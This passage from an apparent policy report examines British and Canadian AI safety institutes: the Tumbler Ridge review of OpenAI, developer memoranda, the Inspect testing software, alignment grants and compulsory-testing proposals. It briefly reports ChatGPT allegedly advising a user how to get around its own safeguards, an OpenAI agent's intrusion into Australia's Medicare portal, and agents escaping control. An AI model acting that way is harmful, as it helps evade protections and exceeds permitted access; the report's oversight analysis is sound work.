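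| Better detection of banned users who return | A system existed before; OpenAI promised improvements after | OpenAI promised it in writing |
| Local help for users in distress | OpenAI already directed users to support; it promised to expand this after | OpenAI promised it in writing |
| Canadian experts in the review of high-risk cases | After | Solomon says OpenAI agreed to assess how to do it |
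| Report on new systems for finding high-risk users | After | Solomon's account only |

The direct police contact is the clearest result of ministerial pressure, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set it up "per the request of the Ministers". O'Leary also acknowledged in the letter that Canadians expected more action and that the company had "heard that message loud and clear". But OpenAI also faced hostile press coverage and an angry provincial premier that week, and might have offered most of the other measures without a meeting in Ottawa.

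Solomon announced the institute's role six days after the letter, so the institute cannot be credited with any of the letter's promises. BetaKit noted that the commitments Altman made on 4 March closely resembled those in the letter. The additions, such as the review of old cases, came from the minister's requests.

A minister can tell a company that an outcome was unacceptable without knowing exactly what went wrong. The institute was in a position to identify the cause. Its experts might have found, for instance, that OpenAI's reviewers saw only a few flagged messages and not the whole conversation, or that the system for catching returning users relied on something as easy to change as an email address. If OpenAI had then fixed the fault and credited the institute, that would have been technical influence, but no such case is public.

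### What the institute was asked to do

Reports differ on what the institute was to examine. The radio station CKOM carried a report that Solomon would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's "model" and advise his office. BetaKit reported that the institute would examine the document OpenAI had promised on its new systems. According to Osman, the experts were to assess the new safety protocols.

To examine the model, the institute's staff would need to hold conversations with ChatGPT and record how it responded to a violent user. Reading the promised document would tell them mainly what OpenAI had chosen to include. To assess the protocols, they would need the company's internal rules and some evidence of how its employees applied them.

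By April the institute's assignment seemed to concern OpenAI's protocols. On 10 April Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of them and was working on a report, and he promised that "we will get accountability" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

This turned out to be premature. On 30 April, eleven weeks after the shooting, Solomon said that the process wasn't finished and that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". According to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026), the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. Asked how far they had got, Solomon guessed that the two sides were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info".

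That is the last public information on the review's progress. In July the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website had no report on OpenAI. It isn't known whether the institute finished one, what it found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

The review may still have happened. Solomon had originally asked for technical advice to his office, which the institute could give in a private memo. A detailed public account of how OpenAI spots dangerous users could also help some of them avoid detection. But it would have been easy to confirm the review was complete without publishing the details, and the word "accountability" suggested that the public would learn something.

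The delay also affected government policy. Solomon said on 30 April that ministers had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". Learning the facts before writing a rule is sensible, but if the government waits for a company to provide them voluntarily, the company can delay regulation by negotiating slowly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose.

OpenAI has since agreed clearer terms with outside reviewers. In November 2026 it announced that four organisations, including METR, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for choosing the scope, settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. No comparable terms are public for the Canadian review, so readers can't tell whether the institute was free to publish what it found.

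### How a review of procedures differs from a test of a model

A tester can check whether a model will help with a violent plan by sending it the same request a hundred times and counting how often it helps. But most of the evidence of how a company handles dangerous users is in the company's own files.

OpenAI's process failed at more than one step in the Tumbler Ridge case. The automated system flagged the account, but the reviewers then applied a threshold that the company now considers too strict. The ban also failed, because the user opened another account and the system for detecting returning users didn't catch her.

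To review such a process, the institute would first need the June 2025 rules and the current ones. Its own experts could then decide each case in a random sample of accounts that OpenAI had banned for violent content but not reported, without knowing what the company had decided. The disagreements would show where OpenAI's threshold lay in practice, which may differ from the written one.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If the experts checked 300 unreported accounts and found none that should have gone to the police, the true share of missed cases could still be as high as 1%, or 100 cases at a company with 10,000 such accounts. The experts would also need to choose the sample themselves, because a company would probably pick cases it had handled well.

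Even this would cover only the accounts that reached a human. Software first decides which conversations to flag, and if its thresholds are too high, nobody at OpenAI sees some of the worrying ones. O'Leary promised that the company would periodically assess these thresholds. The April negotiations over algorithms may have mattered so much because, without information about how the software works, the institute could judge OpenAI's reviewers but not the system that decides what they see. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful with this information, because users who knew what triggers a flag could avoid it.

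The institute could also run a live exercise. With OpenAI's agreement, its staff could write fictional conversations of varying seriousness, enter them from ordinary-looking accounts, and see which ones reached the person who decides whether to notify police. They could then try to regain access after being banned. The exercise would need a way to stop a fictional case before police visited someone's home.

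On 30 April, Marc Miller, the culture minister, warned against treating the case as a mistake by AI alone and called it "fundamentally a human error". On that view, a review of procedures was the right response.

Later reporting has cast doubt on that view. The American magazine Mother Jones published articles on the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT in September and November. According to The Canadian Press's summary of the first article, the chatbot advised her on how to get around its own safeguards. If that is accurate, both the model and the company's staff failed, and the institute would have needed to test the model too.

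Solomon's office said he had not known about these particular conversations before the magazine reported them (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). This was more than six months after he announced the institute's role. His lack of knowledge doesn't prove that the review had failed, because access to a company's protocols need not include a user's chat logs. The journalist behind the articles was also still waiting for answers from OpenAI, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

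### Is this regulation or private surveillance?

OpenAI's promises mean that a private company will scan people's conversations, decide which look dangerous, and report more of them to the police. OpenAI wrote the criteria and can change them. If it reports a Canadian by mistake, that person may never find out why.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot users to the police could harm privacy. He said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring their chatbot conversations. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and some may stop asking for help if they think the police could read what they write.

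Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected the comparison with an email service because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". An email service only carries a message, whereas a chatbot replies to it and may encourage the writer. This difference is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for what the chatbot writes, but a weaker reason for the developer to report what the user writes.

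Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot and one in a million, or 300 people, is planning an attack. If the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 270 attackers and about 300,000 harmless users. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless users and keep all the attackers, the company will report about 3,270 people to the police, of whom only one in 12 will be planning an attack. These rates are invented, but any system that looks for something very rare will have the same problem with false alarms. A looser threshold for flagging users would catch more attackers, but it would also send the police to many more people who were writing a novel or venting their anger.

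OpenAI was already scanning conversations before the shooting, and its staff had read at least some of this user's messages. The main change for privacy is that more of what the company sees will reach the police.

Other critics worried about who sets the reporting threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the promises "cold comfort". He wanted national standards because he said companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds, especially with no apparent consequences for missing them. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, objected to using the threat of regulation to get companies to regulate themselves. He told Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, that regulation is needed "to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it". Jennifer Raso, also of McGill, told Global News that ministers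 should see themselves as responsible for regulating ChatGPT and similar tools.

Eby and Geist would probably disagree about the remedy. A law requiring companies to report more users would address much of Eby's complaint but worsen the problem Geist describes. A law could also protect privacy better than OpenAI's promises do, for example by limiting what companies may pass on, requiring them to publish the number of reports they make, and letting people challenge mistaken reports.

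The government replied that safety came first but it had not forgotten privacy. After the February meeting, Solomon said that when public safety was at stake, companies should report credible warning signs quickly instead of only reviewing them internally. He told BetaKit that a legal duty to report would fit the "light, tight, right" approach to regulation he had set out the year before, and he didn't expect it to stifle innovation. In March he said that the government was considering stronger privacy rules alongside protections against online harm, and that OpenAI would look at how to include Canadian privacy experts in its reviews of high-risk cases. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), a critic of Canada's response, also listed Canadian experts' access to OpenAI's safety office among the company's commitments.

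By the end of April, Solomon was more cautious about a law. "Hard cases make bad laws," he said, and the government had still not decided whether its planned online harms bill would cover chatbots. Solomon has a point, because a threshold designed around one terrible case could suit the thousands of others poorly. But his answer does not resolve Eby's objection, because OpenAI sets the threshold itself until Parliament acts.

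The promises also cover only OpenAI, and a user it bans can open an account with a competitor the same day. In late February, ministers had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their procedures for reporting users, though *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon intended to question other companies.

### Bodies that can compel OpenAI to answer

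Other public bodies have investigated some of the same facts with legal powers that the institute lacks. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation into the shooting, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner's office announced the challenge on 27 October, more than eight months after the shooting, so a power to demand documents doesn't guarantee that they arrive quickly. But this dispute is public, and a judge can settle it. Nobody outside the institute's talks with OpenAI knows what, if anything, the company refused to hand over.

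The province's chief coroner has also announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI.

The government of British Columbia, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence in a California court. OpenAI tried to keep the attacker's chat logs secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law that protects electronic communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy. Corley found that it had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for the logs to be kept secret. Most of the logs are due to be released on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives.

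Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The logs will let outsiders judge how clear the warning signs were. The institute could also use them to check OpenAI's claim that its new criteria would have caught this case, although OpenAI would still have to show it the criteria.

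## Company agreements, shared software and research grants

The institutes and their governments also try to influence developers by signing agreements with companies, giving away testing software, funding research and working with one another. The AI Security Institute says on its homepage that it works with researchers, developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". Ministers often announce this work, so the commitments are well documented. There is much less evidence that developers changed their practices as a result.

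### Britain's memoranda with four developers

In 2025 the British government published memoranda of understanding with four developers. Each memorandum describes what the two sides intend to do together, and all four are voluntary and not legally binding.

| Developer | Published | Signatories | For the institute | For the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February | Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Work on online public services |
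| Cohere | 16 June | Not named in the text | Possible joint research | Possible use of its tools across government; cooperation on defence |
| OpenAI | 21 July | Peter Kyle and Sam Altman | Possible information-sharing programme and safety research | Wider use of its models; possible part in data-centre plans |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December | Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis | Priority access to models; joint research | Possible "Gemini for Government" offer; a Gemini for English schools |

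Only the Google DeepMind agreement promises the institute access to models. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text doesn't specify whether this includes access before release or with the filters off. The agreement lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. If The Telegraph was right that the institute had to regain access to Google DeepMind's unreleased models in October 2026, the institute lacked the promised access for part of the agreement's first year.

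The UK government's other three memoranda offer less. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) states that the two sides "will continue their research collaboration". The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists activities that cooperation "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer still, stating that cooperation "may include exploring research collaborations" with the institute.

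OpenAI and Anthropic did far more for the institute than these texts required. For example, OpenAI's rounds of safeguard testing began in May 2025, two months before it signed. The memoranda probably followed good working relationships and did little to create them, although a chief executive's signature may make it more awkward for a company to drop the work quietly.

The institute also has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind, announced on the same day as the government's. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared data, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. One of the first subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This research could plausibly influence how Google trains its models. If the two teams found that a training method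 made the written reasoning less honest, Google's engineers would hear about it early and could avoid the method. There seems to be no public example of this yet.

### What the companies hope to sell

Most of the text in these memoranda is about using AI rather than making it safer. Anthropic has already won government business since signing its agreement. It says that DSIT, the institute's parent department, chose it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and that this work builds on the memorandum. The assistant will start by helping people find jobs and training.

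The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* notes that civil servants were already using GPT-4o before OpenAI signed its agreement, in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations. Cohere's memorandum allows for the most involvement in policy, because its cooperation on defence might include "informing the development of policy positions".

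All four memoranda say they don't prejudice future procurement. Google's has the most detailed protection, stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over future purchases.

These clauses protect rival suppliers but do little for the institute's testers. None of the four texts mentions a right to publish a critical finding or explains what would happen to the commercial work if the institute published one.

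The commercial side could also help the institute, because a company that wants to sell to the government has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. But ministers who have just put a company's assistant on GOV.UK would be embarrassed to learn that its model is unsafe.

### Canada's agreements with Cohere

Canada made two agreements with Cohere in 2025, and only the first clearly gives the Canadian institute a role. Mark Carney and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, announced that agreement in June alongside Cohere's British memorandum. According to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, Cohere said it would work with the institute on the practical risks of AI and on better security safeguards for models. Cohere also said it would bring AI into government operations and build data centres in Canada.

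The August agreement with Cohere is about adoption and exports. Evan Solomon signed it with Joël Lightbound, the minister for government transformation. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions the institute only as background. The agreement is non-binding, and BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reported that the government had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts through it.

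*Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (Hemmadi, 2025) quotes a spokesperson for Solomon as saying that talks would include "potential future testing or evaluation of its tools". Because the agreement is about adoption, this probably means checking whether the tools are useful to civil servants. The institute's own agreement with Cohere covers safety testing, but no results seem to be public.

The Canadian government has committed much more money to Cohere than to its institute. According to the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* statement, Cohere will receive up to C$240 million, nearly five times the institute's initial budget, towards a C$725 million computing project. Solomon's spokesperson told BetaKit that considering Canadian technology for public use helps to build its credibility abroad. The innovation department, which houses the institute, was also testing a Cohere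 model in a tool that summarises parliamentary committee meetings.

A harsh report on Cohere would therefore embarrass the institute's own department and might reduce a subsidised company's exports. No evidence has emerged that the institute has softened a finding, but it has not made any findings on Cohere public. BetaKit reported in June that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, had registered to lobby the government on several subjects, including providing AI expertise to the institute's team.

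### Inspect, the British institute's free testing software

In April 2024 the British institute released Inspect, its software for testing language models, for anyone to download and change. Testers define each test as a "task", which combines a set of questions, a solver that gets answers from the model, and a scorer that marks them. The solver may just send each question, or it may let the model use tools and make several attempts.

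Suppose a cleaning company wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice about household chemicals. One of its 100 questions is whether you can unblock a drain with bleach and vinegar, and the target answer is no, because the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. The solver sends the question and collects the reply. The scorer then uses a second model to check whether the reply agrees with the target. Inspect repeats this for the other 99 questions, calculates the percentage of correct replies and keeps a log of the messages.

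The company can change one part without changing the others. To find out whether the chatbot does better when it checks its own answers, the company can add that step to the solver. If the score then rises from 80% to 90%, the extra step is the likely reason, because the questions and marking haven't changed. For a hacking test, the solver would let the model run commands and the scorer would check for the hidden flag.

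The AI Security Institute has kept adding to the software. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists dozens of ready-made tests released in November 2024, a toolkit for isolating agents released in August 2025, and Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse transcripts. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software it uses for its own evaluations. A small non-profit can now start testing models without first spending months writing its own programs.

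Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the standard for public bodies, assurance firms and AI companies, but they don't name a developer that uses it now. Some developers probably do, since the software is free, and they could use it without disclosing that.

Even a long list of developers using Inspect would be weak evidence of influence. A company might use it for convenience, to run tests it would otherwise have run with its own software, or to measure how well a model writes code and advertise the score. It would be much better evidence if a developer used Inspect to test for a danger it had never measured and said the institute had given it the idea.

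When a developer and an outside tester disagree, shared software can let both run the same task with the same settings, so the developer can't easily blame a bad score on the tester's methods. But a mistake in a popular task or scorer can mislead everyone who uses it.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders were among the first backers. The Canadian institute contributed C$1 million through CIFAR, about 3% of the fund at the time, according to the Government of Canada (2025).

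The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The companies' combined share must be larger, but the announcement gives no figures for Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications for the funding came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was £450,000 if the projects shared the whole £27 million.

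The institute described three of the winners:

- LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. One question is what a system should remember about its users and what it should deliberately forget.
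- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new way to adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what sort of model the training will produce.

Developers could use the Stanford method directly if it works at a large scale. The economists' ideas would probably reach companies more slowly, perhaps through product design or regulation. The grants were less than ten months old at the start of December 2026, and the fund doesn't seem to have announced any research results. No developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of one of these projects.

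The second round has also been delayed. In February the government said it would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says, without giving a reason, that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute did not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it should not overstretch them. That is a fair worry, because the fund's staff help to shape proposals and can then support researchers throughout their projects. But those staff also know which problems developers are struggling with, and an ordinary research council might not.

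### Working with Canada and the wider network

Britain and Canada announced their partnership in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* committed them to sharing testing expertise and computing power and arranging secondments. The British institute would let its Canadian counterpart use some of its priority time on public supercomputers for joint research. The two prime ministers followed this in June 2025 with a partnership agreement between the institutes, according to the Prime Minister of Canada.

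The governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office said that they would work on compatible security standards and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In 2024 the governments had promised to make staff exchanges easier, but now they planned only to explore them. This suggests that few exchanges had taken place, although people can move between institutes without an announcement. The renewal did not mention shared computers.

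Britain's agreement with the United States, signed in April 2024, was more ambitious, covering joint tests and shared access to models. The two institutes later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together. The British-Canadian statement did not include shared access to models, so the partnership does not by itself give Canadian testers access to unreleased models that developers have shared with Britain.

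The compatible standards could matter most to developers. A company that sells in both countries would rather meet one standard than two, so it has a reason to adopt a joint standard even if neither government requires it. The governments have so far only agreed to work on such standards.

Canada has done more practical testing through the international network of institutes, but no developer seems to have said that the network's joint exercises led it to change a model. As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute had listed no joint exercise by the whole network on its blog after the July 2025 tests of agents. Its posts about the network's 2026 meetings covered good practice and open questions in evaluation.

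### Does reliance on companies weaken the institutes?

One objection to this cooperation is that the institutes depend on the companies they are supposed to examine. The companies provide access to models, some of the research money and many of the people with relevant experience. An institute could become too friendly to the companies without anyone acting corruptly, for example if a manager delayed an awkward study until after a donation.

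Commercial ties add to the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools would be more likely to favour the company in policy decisions. The British institute isn't a regulator, but it answers to ministers who buy these tools and want others to use them.

OpenAI's money is less worrying than it first looks because the testers' salaries don't depend on it. The state pays for the institute's core budget and promised the additional £120 million in October 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million went to outside research, and the institute oversees the choice of projects. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence that choice, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This is believable, though a donor can gain some goodwill without choosing the projects.

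Britain's planned biosecurity laboratory may depend more heavily on companies. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the state will put in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits. The companies set the price of their own credits, which may cost them much less than £200 million to provide. The laboratory could also find it hard to switch suppliers once its scientists have built their work around these models.

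Staff are the hardest part of the institute to keep separate from industry. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project page lists its senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its priority access to top models, as reasons to work there. Critics could cite both as evidence that it is too close to the industry. Civil service rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving government help with the clearest cases, but they can't stop staff from hoping to work at a company again.

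Academics can also have conflicts of interest. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and his non-profit won one of its grants. The institute's account of the selection mentions reviewers and a moderation board but not the advisory board, so he may have had no part in the decision, though the account does not state this explicitly.

The best evidence of the institute's independence is what it publishes about its funders. OpenAI's contribution became public in February 2026. In September the institute published its simulation results for GPT-6 Astra, which were much worse than those for the company's earlier models. Anthropic is also a funder, and its Mythos 5 accounted for most of the bad behaviour in the institute's August incident report. If funding had compromised the institute, it would probably have been less open about these results. Outsiders cannot tell, however, whether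 it has withheld or softened other findings.

The governments could reduce this doubt without giving up much. A future memorandum could state that the institute may publish its main findings after a fixed period, removing only dangerous details and trade secrets, and that the company's commercial work will not depend on the findings. Developers might refuse, or grant less access in return. Canada is well placed to try this first, because it has promised transparent evaluations and has little access to lose.

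## Proposals to make testing compulsory

In 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 it had apparently not introduced a dedicated bill, though in October it proposed adding powers over AI companies to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Canada's government introduced a general AI bill in 2022, but it lapsed, and it would not have required developers to submit models to a government tester before release.

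### Britain's promised bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the "handful" of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's planned laws, mentioned requirements for these developers but did not name a bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. He planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, which would have given it more independence from ministers.

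Newspapers reported in 2025 that the original bill was short and would have required companies to hand over models to the institute for testing. Ministers delayed it, partly to align with the new Trump administration and partly because they feared deterring AI companies. They then decided on a larger bill that would also cover copyright. This made the testing rules depend on settling a much harder dispute between AI companies and musicians, authors and film-makers.

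The delay annoyed people on both sides of the argument. In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, one peer complained that companies had to prepare for "potentially heavy-handed measures" while ministers left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another wanted "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers", and thought international technical standards would be a good basis for it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). In June a peer called for principles such as transparency and accountability to be put on a statutory footing (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

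Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill on AI regulation in 2023 and again in 2025, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

Ministers mostly replied that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan answered that regulation at the point of use was right for the "vast majority" of systems. Westminster Brief reported that in May a minister gave MPs a similar answer and pointed to new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 over unregulated chatbots.

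This approach suits a tool with one purpose, such as software that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can check it. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because a criminal who uses one to break into a hospital's computers won't seek a regulator's approval. Narayan's phrase "vast majority" did allow for frontier models to be treated differently.

Narayan went a little further on 8 July at a Business and Trade Committee hearing, published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but noted that the institute already received early access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, eWeek reported this as the government's position after the summer's incidents, although Narayan had spoken before they happened. His reassurance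 was also soon out of date, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than two months after the hearing without giving it to the institute.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or he was considering new statutory requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about Anthropic's decision. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security.

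### The plans of October 2026

Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan announced security plans in a speech at Imperial College London.

Most of the plans concerned defence against attacks. Ministers would use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, and the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for cyber policy on ways to contain AI agents that get out of control. Narayan also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and would ensure that "serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed", according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security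 Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Narayan added that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

An incident-reporting rule would require companies to tell the government what had already gone wrong, but not to give the institute models to test before launch. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the rule's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". She added that companies have to notice an incident before they can report it. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose.

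The amendment that followed seems broader than the speech. Smith (2026) reported on 24 October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that ministers had tabled a new clause giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith's reading is right, this is the closest Britain has come to compulsory testing.

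A power to test models would not by itself require developers to submit every new one. Ministers could use the power only after a disaster, or never. They could also use it mainly as a threat, which might be enough to make a reluctant developer cooperate. When the Prime Minister's Office summarised the bill on 30 November, it mentioned tougher rules for essential services, fines, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but no power to test models.

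### The institute's letter to the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote to Burnham on 29 November about the speed of AI development. The next day, Burnham read parts of the four-page letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, and published the letter that afternoon.

The directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They believed, though again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

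They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same Reuters report also quotes the letter as saying that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are the prime minister's own comment on the letter.

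None of the passages quoted in the committee or by Reuters contains a call for a testing law, but they support a law that covers AI development inside companies more than one that applies only at release. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, the most dangerous period may come before a company has anything to sell.

Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he wants the G20 countries to reach during Britain's presidency in 2027. The principles are human control, transparency about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". The government also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

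These principles would require a lot of developers if they became law, but they are voluntary for now. Liam Byrne, whose committee had just listed the missing powers, asked Prime Minister Burnham whether companies would follow the principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

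### Canada's lapsed act and its replacements

The Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems, which the government planned to define later in regulations. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of these systems, keep records and tell the minister about serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit and, if a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, ordered a company to stop using it.

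In 2023 the Canadian government proposed amendments to the bill that would have added duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, had Parliament prorogued. It gave the Canadian institute no role because the government had written it more than two years before the institute opened.

While the bill was before Parliament, the government launched a voluntary code in September 2023 as a stopgap for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. Signatories agreed to test their systems for weaknesses, and developers of systems for public use also agreed to several safeguards, including outside audits before release. These commitments addressed pre-release testing more directly than anything in the act. But the companies chose their own auditors, and the code set no penalty for a missed audit. The code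 also predates the institute and gives it no role.

The AI for All strategy of June 2026 did not revive the act. According to the law firm Blakes, the government is likely to build on its earlier privacy and online harms bills instead of proposing a comprehensive AI law. The planned safety legislation would address harms such as online violence and algorithmic bias, especially harms to children. The strategy also promised a certificate for trustworthy AI products, but Blakes found it unclear whether ministers had prepared any legislation to support it. The strategy promised the institute money for evaluations but no accompanying powers, and it did not state a role for the institute in the safety legislation or the certificate scheme.

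A voluntary certificate is likely to attract the wrong companies. A business that sells invoice software to cautious customers has good reason to apply, but a developer that thinks its model might fail can choose not to.

Canadian ministers have been more ambitious abroad than at home. On 22 September Evan Solomon said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the major economies. The Financial Stability Board cannot compel banks to act and relies on each country to apply its standards. A technology board built the same way would need national laws to make testing compulsory.

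In November Canada joined five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies committed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Britain did not sign either.

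### What a testing law has to decide

"Compulsory testing" could mean anything from publishing a safety report to waiting for a government's permission to launch. Any law must specify which models it covers, when developers must give notice, what access they must provide, whether anyone can stop a release, and what happens if a developer refuses to comply. Existing laws give some idea of the range. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

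| Choice | Canada's lapsed act | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
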